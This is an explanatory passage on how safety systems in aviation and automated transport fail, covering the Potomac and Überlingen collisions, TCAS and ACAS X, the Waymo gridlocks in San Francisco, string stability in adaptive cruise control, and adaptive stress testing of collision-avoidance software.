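The NTSB placed the probable cause mainly with the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to review it regularly or act on recommendations to reduce the risk of collision. The board also blamed the air traffic system for relying too much on visual separation to keep traffic moving. Other causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's high workload, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors. The board listed the limits of the alerting equipment only as a contributing factor.

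The danger was evident in the FAA's own flight-track data before the collision. Between January 2018 and February 2025, the data included 348 cases in which a helicopter on this route or the one it joined came within 500 feet of an airliner or other aeroplane using the airport. The FAA couldn't produce records of the annual route reviews that its rules required. In March 2025 it removed the stretch of route where the aircraft had collided.

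A collision can be rare even though the situation that leads to it is common. From October 2021 to December 2024, helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month, or 4,680 times a year. Suppose five safeguards protect each encounter and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 encounters, or about once every 21 years.

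Now suppose that the first failure doubles the chance that each of the other four will fail. The chance that all five fail becomes

0.1 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00016,

which is about one collision every 16 months. The numbers are invented, but the dependence is realistic. Once the instructor had the wrong jet in mind, he was less likely to search in the right direction or to question the controller's next call. His confident replies also gave the controller less reason to intervene.

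### Why TCAS gave no instruction

The jet's TCAS was tracking the helicopter through its transponder and gave a traffic advisory at a height of 448 feet. It could not then give a resolution advisory, because TCAS blocks those below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending and below 1,100 feet when it is climbing. During descent, TCAS also stops the spoken traffic warning below 400 feet, so if the jet had been 50 feet lower, its crew would have received the advisory only as a yellow word on a display.

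Wagner describes these inhibit altitudes as a trade-off to limit nuisance alerts. When engineers designed TCAS, aircraft waiting on the ground could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land, which could make pilots abandon a safe landing. Newer transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes part of the problem, but nobody lowered the inhibit altitudes in response.

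The jet had no ADS-B In, and wrong transponder settings kept the helicopter from sending ADS-B Out. The NTSB found that the missing broadcast made no difference, because the jet could not have received it and radar was already tracking the helicopter. ADS-B In on the jet would still have been useful, because ground stations rebroadcast the radar positions of aircraft that don't transmit their own. In a simulation, a traffic display using these positions would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and again at 35 seconds.

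The helicopter pilots had tablets that could have shown a warning 48 seconds before the collision. Army pilots said they didn't watch their tablets when flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not play the tablets' sound.

### Why most conflict alerts are false alarms

The tower's conflict alert is a separate system that uses radar. One algorithm projects aircraft forward in a straight line, another looks for dangerous manoeuvres, and a third checks whether aircraft are already too close. All three set off the same alert, so the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is.

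Conflict alerts were audible during 18 of the controller's radio calls in the half-hour before the collision, though the same alert probably continued across some of those calls. Research that the NTSB cites examined 607 alerts at 22 air traffic facilities and estimated that 81–87% were nuisance alerts. Many involved aircraft already diverging or conflicts the controller had already dealt with. In 67% of the cases where controllers acted, they did so before the alert.

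When real danger is rare, even an accurate alarm gives mostly false alerts. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 close passes would become dangerous without intervention. An alarm that catches all ten but also goes off in 0.5% of the others will produce 10 true alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 83% of its alerts will be false. Making the alarm trigger earlier would give controllers more time, but it would usually be wrong more often because it would have to predict further ahead.

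The controller called the helicopter about six seconds after the alert over the Potomac began, once he had finished with another aircraft. He asked a question instead of giving the urgent warning, with a suggested turn or climb, that FAA procedure provides for. An alert that showed how serious the conflict was might have prompted that warning, and the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop such alerts.

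### Replaying the encounter with newer equipment

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with different collision-avoidance systems. It ran each setup at least 100 times, varying the errors in the measured positions. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and obeyed resolution advisories after a five-second delay.

| Change | Result compared with the jet's existing TCAS |
|---|---|
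| ACAS Xa on the jet, same inhibit altitudes | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
| TCAS on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk of a near mid-air collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, resolution advisories down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| Developmental ACAS Xr on the helicopter, TCAS on the jet unchanged | Risk more than 50% lower |

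An extra eight seconds could have helped the jet's crew look for the helicopter, but they were busy turning onto the final approach and had learned not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. Lower inhibit altitudes matter more because they let the collision-avoidance system give an instruction that pilots must obey, and the jet's crew would probably have followed one.

These figures apply to a single encounter already known to have ended in a collision. They don't account for other airports, where lower inhibit altitudes might allow a new resolution advisory to interrupt a safe landing. FAA studies of ordinary traffic are encouraging on this point, since ACAS Xa produced 65% fewer alerts than TCAS while improving safety by 20%. The NTSB asked the FAA to study lower inhibit altitudes first and to require them only if they prove safe. When the board finished its report, no airline was using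 ACAS Xa, although the system's technical standard dates from 2018.

### Überlingen: two opposite instructions

A resolution advisory prevents a collision only if pilots follow it. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft and covering another workstation while his colleague rested. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger but couldn't reach him by telephone, because the main line was down for maintenance and the backup had failed.

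The sequence in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, lasted less than a minute:

1. Fifty seconds before the collision, the Boeing's TCAS gave a traffic advisory.
2. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
3. Seven seconds after that, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, while the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who soon repeated his instruction.
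4. With both aircraft descending, TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster.
5. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent to Zurich 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller did not take it in.
6. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died.

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, since they gave opposite advice, but they could not make both crews follow it. The controller had no display of the TCAS advice and depended on the pilots to report it by radio. The Boeing's crew did so 23 seconds after receiving the TCAS instruction to descend.

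The BFU found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev's crew had descended against TCAS advice. It also found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had for years tolerated having only one controller working on quiet nights. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

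International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

Engineers also changed the TCAS software. It could already reverse its advice during an encounter, for example from "descend" to "climb", but it could fail to do so when two aircraft descended together at almost the same height. Version 7.1 checks whether the aircraft are climbing or descending as advised. In an encounter like the one at Überlingen, it should detect that the Tupolev is descending despite its instruction to climb and tell the Boeing to climb instead. The update also replaced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "Level off, level off".

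The jet over the Potomac still had TCAS version 7.0. The upgrade would not have helped, because TCAS couldn't give any resolution advisory at that height.

### When avoiding one aircraft creates the next conflict

Drones delivering parcels over a city may have much less room to manoeuvre than an airliner at cruising altitude, which usually has free air above or below it. Suppose drones A and B approach each other head-on, and A turns right to avoid B. The turn takes A into the path of C, which slows down, and D then has to swerve around C. *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* (2010) calls such a chain of forced manoeuvres the domino effect.

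A "conflict" is a predicted loss of safe spacing between aircraft. *Aircraft Conflict Resolution* (2024) states that n aircraft can have at most n(n − 1)/2 conflicts, one for each pair. Ten aircraft can therefore have up to 45 conflicts, and a hundred can have up to 4,950. *An Empirically grounded Agent Based simulator for the Air Traffic Management* (2016) simulated traffic in the airspace controlled from Rome and found that conflicts rose with the square of the number of aircraft, so doubling the traffic roughly quadrupled the conflicts.

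The domino effect parameter measures how many conflicts avoidance adds or removes. Researchers simulate the same traffic twice, once with every aircraft holding its course and once with avoidance switched on:

domino effect parameter = (conflicts with avoidance ÷ conflicts without avoidance) − 1

If 100 conflicts become 130, the parameter is 0.3. A negative value means manoeuvres removed more conflicts than they created, which can happen when one turn avoids two aircraft.

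A simple model shows why the effect can grow suddenly. Let each avoidance manoeuvre create r new conflicts on average. One original conflict then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

conflicts, as long as r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8, and 10 when r is 0.9. At 1 or above, the chain of manoeuvres no longer dies out on average. Since r rises as the airspace fills, a modest increase in traffic can have little effect at first and a very large one later.

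*Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) tested several sets of avoidance rules on a simplified network of routes. One set kept three aircraft apart but let some lose separation when there were four, while the other sets kept all four apart. Even with three aircraft, the first set sometimes caused a livelock, in which aircraft keep manoeuvring around each other without making progress. A system can therefore pass every separation test with two or three aircraft and still fail with four.

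Drones can avoid many conflicts if a central computer plans their flights before take-off. In *A Simulation Framework for Fast Design Space Exploration of Unmanned Air System* (2019), 9.22% of unmanaged flights had conflicts when drones flew straight to their destinations, and 21.78% did when drones followed a street-like grid, probably because the grid concentrated them on the same lines. Central planning removed every conflict and made the average flight only 0.95% longer, but the simulator also cancelled a few launches that it predicted would cause conflicts.

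Drones that avoid each other without a central plan need to know where their neighbours are, and they often learn this from radio messages. Suppose each drone sends its position once a second in a one-millisecond message, all drones in range share one channel, and any overlap destroys both messages. A message then gets through only if no other drone starts transmitting within a millisecond of its start. With N other drones in range, the chance of this is about e^(−0.002N).

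| Other drones in range | Messages lost | Chance of losing five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 63% | About 1 in 10 |

Two drones flying towards each other at 20 metres per second each close a gap of 200 metres in those five seconds. Real receivers can often decode the stronger of two overlapping signals, and designers can assign each drone its own time to transmit, so losses should be lower than in this example. But crowding still makes messages less reliable while increasing the drones' need for them.

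Few simulations of dense traffic include all these problems at once. *PB-STDG* (2026) models drones flying along air lanes, with radio signals that weaken with distance. But it leaves out satellite positioning errors and removes drones as soon as they collide, so a damaged one can't fall into the lane below. Its collision rates may therefore be too low for a real city.

Central planning also allows denser traffic than drones could manage by themselves. If the link to the planner fails, they have to avoid each other in airspace that was safe only because of the plan. It would be safer to limit traffic to the number of drones that can still keep apart, or land, without the link.

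## How can a fleet of automated cars jam a city?

A fleet of automated cars can jam a city when many of them cannot determine how to proceed and stop where they are at about the same time. This can happen without a collision, a broken sensor or a lost link. In Wuhan, the cars probably did lose contact with a server, but in San Francisco in December 2025, by Waymo's account, the cars' requests reached its remote assistants, who could not answer them fast enough.

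### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, and officials advised residents to stay at home. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

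Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks a remote assistant to confirm that the car can safely cross, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company reports no notable trouble in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stayed at dark junctions.

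*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and also draws on fire, police and emergency dispatch records.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation, finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to Waymo's remote assistants surge. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
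| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire. A Waymo blocks Grant Avenue and holds up one of their units. |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about the car on Grant Avenue. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and steps up efforts to park or recall its cars. |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem robotaxis than at any other time that day. |

Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo also delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. In all, the city identified 42 incidents with automated vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and it believes busy staff left many more unrecorded. The fire crew was blocked at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote assistants probably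 does not explain every case.

### Did 1,500 cars stall?

SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis stalled" during the blackout. This can't be a count of cars, because Waymo had only 829 in the area. The company's filing lists 1,593 "stoppage events", which the state defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The average was nearly two per car, though some cars may have stopped many times and others not at all.

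Waymo adds that the count may include cars that were stuck in traffic or behind another stationary vehicle. Only an expert who reviewed each stop could tell whether the car had needed help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The city calculated that up to 64 stops could have required someone to retrieve the car, and SFCTA puts the number at 63 or more. Some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

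The number of stops is a poor measure of the disruption unless we also know how long they lasted. The 1,593 stops would add up to 53 hours if each lasted two minutes, and to 531 hours if each lasted 20. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### Why the answers came late

Waymo later attributed the delays to a backlog of confirmation requests. This fits the late-afternoon surge better than a lost mobile connection, which experts suspected in the first days after the blackout, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. Their suspicion was reasonable because the power cut had also disrupted mobile networks, and patchy coverage could have made some delays worse. Waymo is the only source for the number of requests.

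Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. His criticism of the timing is fair, but the software was also part of the problem, since it determined how often the cars sent requests for help.

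Waymo's remedies address both parts. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and that they worked in smaller outages.

### A queue with ten helpers

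An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has ten remote helpers who each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. On an ordinary day the cars send 300 requests an hour, so the helpers are idle half the time.

Then the traffic lights go dark and demand rises to 3,000 requests an hour. The backlog begins to grow by

3,000 − 600 = 2,400 requests per hour.

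At that rate, 400 cars would be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car to ask would wait 40 minutes for an answer.

The backlog can't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. When all 800 cars were moving, they sent 3,000 requests an hour, or 3.75 each. Once 640 cars are waiting, the other 160 send 160 × 3.75 = 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the helpers can clear. Four-fifths of the fleet is then standing still, and each stopped car waits about 64 minutes.

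| During the blackout | Cars waiting | Wait per request |
|---|---|---|
| Ten helpers | 640 | 64 minutes |
| Thirty helpers | 320 | 11 minutes |
| Ten helpers, and cars skip five of every six requests | About 10 | Just over a minute |

Tripling the staff still leaves 320 cars in the road. Cutting requests to 500 an hour works much better because the original ten helpers can handle that many. But the company would have to be confident that the cars could cross safely without requesting help.

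Suspending the service late does little good at first. In the example, ten helpers would need more than an hour to clear a backlog of 640 requests, even if no car sent another. In San Francisco, the city's reports similarly peaked in the two hours after Waymo stopped taking passengers.

### Why a cautious rule fails for a whole fleet

"If unsure, stop and ask" is a sound rule for one car. It delays the car by perhaps half a minute at the junction and may prevent a serious crash. An engineer who tested it on one car at one dark traffic light would have good reason to approve it.

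The delay caused by a car's request for help depends on how many other cars send requests at the same time. When the helpers are free, a request delays only the car that sends it, but in a blackout it also delays every car behind it in the queue, as well as the buses and ambulances behind those cars.

A blackout is a common cause that makes hundreds of cars request help at once. Ordinary operating records would not have revealed this danger. If requests come independently at an average of 300 an hour, the hourly number will usually stay within about 35 of that average and practically never reach 600, so a capacity of 600 would look excessive judging by those records.

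A fleet therefore needs a rule that changes with the length of the queue. When replies are slow, a car might ask only at unusually difficult junctions, or pull over before it reaches the area without power. Staff also have to notice a power cut early, while the cars can still move. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. A city that plans for earthquakes can foresee a power cut, but having hundreds of driverless cars on the road during one was rare.

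### When robotaxis block one another

More staff would not have cleared every street, because some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points to images of this from the blackout in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He argues that staff may need to free certain cars before others, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

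Suppose five robotaxis are lined up at a junction where the traffic lights are out, and the helpers answer the last car first. That car now has permission to cross, but it is stuck behind the other four. By the time they have gone, the traffic has changed and it has to request permission again, so the first answer was wasted. If the helpers start at the front of the line and work back, each answer lets one car go.

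Smith also suspects that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He presents this as speculation about Waymo, but according to SFCTA, the company has since told city officials that it now sorts operational problems by priority.

Firefighters have seen a similar pattern. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of their local union, describes robotaxis travelling in a long line and says that if the first one can't handle a situation, the rest get stuck too.

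### The Fourth of July gridlock

On 4 July 2026 San Francisco's robotaxis jammed streets again, this time without a power outage. More than 100,000 people came to the north of the city to watch fireworks on the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed to traffic. Dozens of Waymos got stuck in or near the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge with few roads in and out.

KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars blocked a parking area for hours. Waymo said that many of its cars drove away once the traffic cleared, but that others ran out of charge while idling and had to be towed. The company would not say how many needed a tow.

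Electric cars use little energy when they stand still, but a driverless one has to keep its computers and sensors running. If these and the air conditioning draw 2.5 kilowatts, a car that enters a traffic jam with 10 kilowatt-hours left will have a flat battery after four hours. A remote assistant can't move it, and the tow truck has to get through the same traffic. Every stranded car prolongs the jam, which gives the other cars more time to run down their batteries.

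The cars may also have had trouble getting help. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that many people in the area lost mobile phone service, though no source establishes whether the Waymos lost their connections. Koopman told ABC7 that even with a connection, a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once.

It is also unclear how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes a line of stalled Waymos on Edie Road, a key connection in the Presidio. Uber told city officials that a few obstructions can affect a whole network when there are few ways in and out. That is true, but Uber competes with Waymo. Its own data show that at 9 p.m. two-thirds of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 mph or less, so people who drove themselves were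 stuck too. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos one part of a "stew of bad things".

Waymo and the city had coordinated in advance, according to Chang (2026) in *Executive Director's Report*. The result is more worrying than the blackout in one respect, because everyone knew the date of the fireworks. The mayor asked the state for new standards, which would give operators more duties. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that officials restricted automated vehicles in October during Fleet Week, a naval festival that draws large crowds. They said they had based the restrictions on lessons from July.

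### How a line of cars can amplify braking

Automated cars can also start a jam while all of them are moving. If a car slows slightly and the next one slows a little more, the braking can grow from car to car until a car far behind has to stop. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if such a disturbance shrinks as it travels backwards, and string unstable if it grows.

The effect is easiest to study in adaptive cruise control, which many ordinary cars have. The system measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts speed to keep a chosen time gap, h. With a two-second gap, a car reaches any point on the road two seconds after the car in front has left it.

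To test a line of identical cars, engineers let the first car's speed rise and fall in a regular rhythm and compare the next car's swings with it. The ratio is the transfer function, Γ. String stability requires

|Γ(jω)| ≤ 1 for every ω,

where ω is the frequency of the oscillation and j is the square root of −1. If the ratio is 1.1 at some frequency, a swing of 1 mph at that frequency grows to almost 7 mph after 20 cars.

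A simple cruise controller corrects errors in distance and differences in speed:

acceleration = k₁ × (distance − h × own speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed).

The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it reacts. If the car carries out these commands without delay, the transfer function is

Γ(s) = (k₂s + k₁) / (s² + (k₂ + k₁h)s + k₁).

Substituting jω for s and requiring that the top be no larger than the bottom gives

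k₁² + k₂²ω² ≤ (k₁ − ω²)² + (k₂ + k₁h)²ω².

After the equal terms cancel, dividing by ω² leaves

0 ≤ ω² − 2k₁ + 2k₁k₂h + k₁²h².

This is hardest to satisfy for very slow oscillations, where ω² is close to zero. The time gap must therefore be long enough that

k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2.

Milanés and Shladover (2014), in *Modeling Cooperative and Autonomous Adaptive Cruise Control Dynamic Responses Using Experimental Data*, fitted this kind of controller to a production system and found k₁ = 0.23 and k₂ = 0.07. With those values, the shortest string-stable gap is about 2.7 seconds, but the shortest setting on the cars was 1.1 seconds. At that setting, the formula predicts that a speed oscillation with a 15-second period will grow by 59% from one car to the next, reaching four times its original size by the third follower.

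In their road tests, a line of four cars using the production system was unstable, as predicted, with changes in speed growing from car to car. For *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter and colleagues (2021) drove more than 1,200 miles with seven other models from two manufacturers and fitted a similar equation to each. All seven were string unstable.

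Human drivers also create stop-and-go waves. In an experiment in Japan that Sugiyama and colleagues published in 2008, 22 people drove round a 230-metre circle and tried to keep a steady speed. Waves soon formed, although nothing blocked the road. In a similar test in Arizona, Stern and colleagues damped the waves by carefully controlling the speed of a single car. Instability comes from how a controller reacts and how closely it follows the car ahead, and engineers can change both.

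### What happens when the messages stop

Cars can shorten the gap safely by broadcasting their acceleration. The car behind can then detect braking before the distance between them has changed much. In the tests by Milanés and Shladover, cars that exchanged such messages followed one another smoothly at a gap of just 0.6 seconds.

The formula shows why the messages help. Suppose the controller adds a fraction g of the acceleration that the car ahead reports. If the messages arrive instantly, the condition becomes

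k₁h² + 2k₂h ≥ 2(1 − g).

With the same k₁ and k₂ as before, the required gap changes as follows:

| Information about the acceleration of the car ahead | Shortest stable gap | Distance at 67 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, with g = 0.9 | 0.7 seconds | 20 metres |
| Radar estimate, with g = 0.5 | 1.8 seconds | 54 metres |
| None | 2.7 seconds | 80 metres |

Messages take time to arrive, and engines and brakes take time to respond, so actual gaps need to be somewhat longer. If the controller reacted more strongly to distance errors, a car without messages would need a shorter gap, but the ride would be rougher and the controller would also react more to sensor noise.

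If the messages stop, a car that was following at 20 metres has to drop back by about 60 metres. Until it does, the line is string unstable, and the car is dangerously close to the one ahead because it no longer gets early warning of hard braking. To open the gap in 30 seconds, it has to drive about two metres per second slower than the car ahead.

A single car can easily drop back to widen its gap. But if radio interference cuts off all ten cars in a line, each has to drop back from a car that is itself slowing down. If each tried to widen its gap by 60 metres in 30 seconds, the last car would have to drive 18 metres per second slower than the first, at about 27 mph instead of 67. The necessary gaps shrink as the cars slow, so the actual drop in speed would be smaller, but it could still start a jam in the traffic behind.

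The cars can avoid such a sharp slowdown by opening the gaps over several minutes. While they are still too close, they use radar to estimate how hard the car ahead is braking, and that estimate has to be good enough to prevent collisions.

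## How does a program search for the most likely way to fail?

An engineer can use algebra to find the gap at which a simple cruise controller makes a line of cars unstable, but the full software of ACAS X is too complicated for that. Mathematicians have proved some properties of its core, but Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that such proofs usually need a simplified model of the system. Random simulation can run the real software but hardly ever produces a failure.

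Adaptive stress testing also runs the real software in a simulator, but a search program chooses the disturbances instead of leaving them to chance. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. If the search ignored likelihood, its results would be of little use, because it could always make an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment, which no driving software could avoid.

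### How the search keeps score

The method treats the simulator as a game that the search program plays against the system under test:

1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft 40 seconds from crossing paths.
2. The search program picks a disturbance for the next second, for example a slight turn by one pilot.
3. The system under test reacts, the simulator moves everything forward one second, and it reports how likely the disturbance was.
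4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there is a failure or time runs out.
5. The program adds up the reward for the run and uses it to choose disturbances in the next one.

The total reward for a run of n steps is

log p(x₁ | s₁) + log p(x₂ | s₂) + … + log p(xₙ | sₙ) + E.

Here xₜ is the disturbance and sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t. The term p(xₜ | sₜ) is the likelihood of that disturbance in that state, according to a model the engineers supply. The likelihood of a whole sequence is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that maximises total reward.

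The last term, E, is a fixed bonus, R_E, if the run ends in failure and −d otherwise, where d is the miss distance. For aircraft, d is the distance between them at their closest point.

The first version of the formula gave every run without a failure a reward of minus infinity. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, explains that the search therefore could not tell a near miss from a distant one, so it was largely random until it happened to hit a failure. They introduced the miss distance to solve this.

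Four invented runs, with R_E set to zero, show how the score guides the search:

| Run | Sum of log-likelihoods | Closest approach | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flying | −2 | 3,000 feet | −3,002 |
| One unusual turn | −15 | 700 feet | −715 |
| Several sharp manoeuvres | −40 | Near mid-air collision | −40 |
| Several mild manoeuvres | −22 | Near mid-air collision | −22 |

At first the search improves its score mainly by bringing the aircraft closer together. Once it finds failures, the distance no longer affects the score, and the search improves it by finding more likely ways to cause them.

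### Why it favours chains of small errors

Suppose a sensor makes an independent, normally distributed error every second, and the system fails if five consecutive errors add up to five standard deviations. If z₁ to z₅ are the errors measured in standard deviations, the logarithm of their joint probability density is

constant − (z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄² + z₅²)/2.

Five errors of one standard deviation each subtract 5/2 = 2.5 from the constant. One error of five standard deviations, with the other four at zero, subtracts 25/2 = 12.5. The difference is 10, so the chain of small errors has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability density of the single large error. Spreading the same total error over ten seconds would subtract only 1.25.

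The search will therefore tend to find failures like the altimeter errors over the Potomac, where several errors, each within its limit, added up to about 100 feet. This is useful because people who write test cases by hand tend to think of one dramatic fault. But the search favors combinations of small errors only if the system responds to their sum. On Qantas flight 72, the flight computers responded to two brief spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and a chain of small errors would have had no effect.

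### Searching with random seeds

The FAA gave the researchers ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. So they could not save an encounter partway through and return to it, as a chess program can return to an earlier position to try another move.

The search program gives the simulator a new seed for each second's random draws, so it can return to the twelfth second, for example, by restarting the simulation and replaying the first 12 seeds.

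Monte Carlo tree search organises these lists as a tree, in which each branch is a seed and each node is the list of seeds that leads there. In each run, the program follows branches from the root until it reaches a new node. It adds this node to the tree, finishes the run with random seeds, and uses the reward to update the averages along the path.

To choose among the seeds it has already tried at a node, the program picks the one with the highest value of

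Q + c × √(ln N / n).

Q is the average reward of runs that continued with that seed, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of times the program has chosen the seed there. The constant c controls how much the program explores. The ACAS X study set it to 100.

Suppose a node has had 100 visits. One seed has an average reward of −300 over 60 runs, and another has −350 over five. The program scores each seed by adding an exploration bonus to its average, and the bonus shrinks as the seed collects more runs. The scores are about −272 and −254, so the program tries the second seed again although its average is worse.

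There are far too many seeds to try, so another rule limits how quickly the program adds new ones. With the study's settings, a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits.

A serious disadvantage of seeds is that neighboring ones, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated disturbances, so the program cannot learn that a slightly sharper turn would bring the aircraft closer. Deep reinforcement learning avoids this by training a neural network that takes the simulation's state as input and outputs the disturbances directly. The network can then apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, but it needs a simulator that exposes its state.

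### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS Xa while the FAA was still developing it. They drew the starting positions for two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of American radar data, choosing ones likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. The simulated sensors made no errors. The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no advisory. The pilots obeyed an initial advisory after five seconds and any later change to it after three.

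| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | From the radar model | Evenly spaced on a circle, all heading for its centre |
| Encounters searched | 100 | 100 |
| Runs per encounter | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Encounters in which the search found a near mid-air collision | 18 | 25 |

The researchers also ran tree search and random sampling on a laptop for equal amounts of computing time, up to about 40 minutes. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions when given more time, while random sampling found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the program was steering the aircraft towards each other.

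Most of the two-aircraft failures had several causes. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. That pilot, now below the other aircraft, then began to climb towards it. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilots' further delay in responding left too little time. In other cases a pilot accelerated hard against the advisory before obeying it, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Pilots rarely fly like this, and the simulator left out the earlier traffic advisories that would make such manoeuvres even rarer.

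The three-aircraft search found a more interesting weakness. Coordination messages work between two aircraft at a time, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. It normally holds level while they go above and below it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages, so ACAS X instructed them all to keep the same vertical speed, and they converged at the same height. The ACAS X team already knew about the problem and was working on it, but the search found it independently, which is good evidence that the method can discover real design flaws.

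### Where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not

A regulator replacing TCAS also needs to know whether the new system fails where the old one would have succeeded. Differential adaptive stress testing searches for such cases by running two copies of the same encounter, one with each system. Both copies receive the same seeds, so their disturbances match until the systems give different advice.

To find failures of ACAS X alone, the program maximises

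E(ACAS X) − E(TCAS) + the log-likelihoods of both runs.

E has the same meaning as before. The score is highest when ACAS X fails and TCAS keeps the aircraft far apart.

In the differential study, Lee and colleagues added a penalty for pilots who accelerated heavily against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about those failures. Each encounter took three hours on one processor, twice as long as an ordinary search. The 2,700 encounters needed 8,100 processor-hours, nearly a year on a single processor, though the work could be split among many.

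The researchers kept the ten best runs from each encounter and then repeated the experiment with the two systems swapped.

| | Near mid-air collisions | Starting encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

The second column is the better comparison, because several runs from one encounter may be nearly the same. If the two systems were equally weak, a gap as large as 22 to 10 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in 20. Random simulations of large sets of encounters provide stronger evidence for ACAS X, which reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision in them by 17% to 54%.

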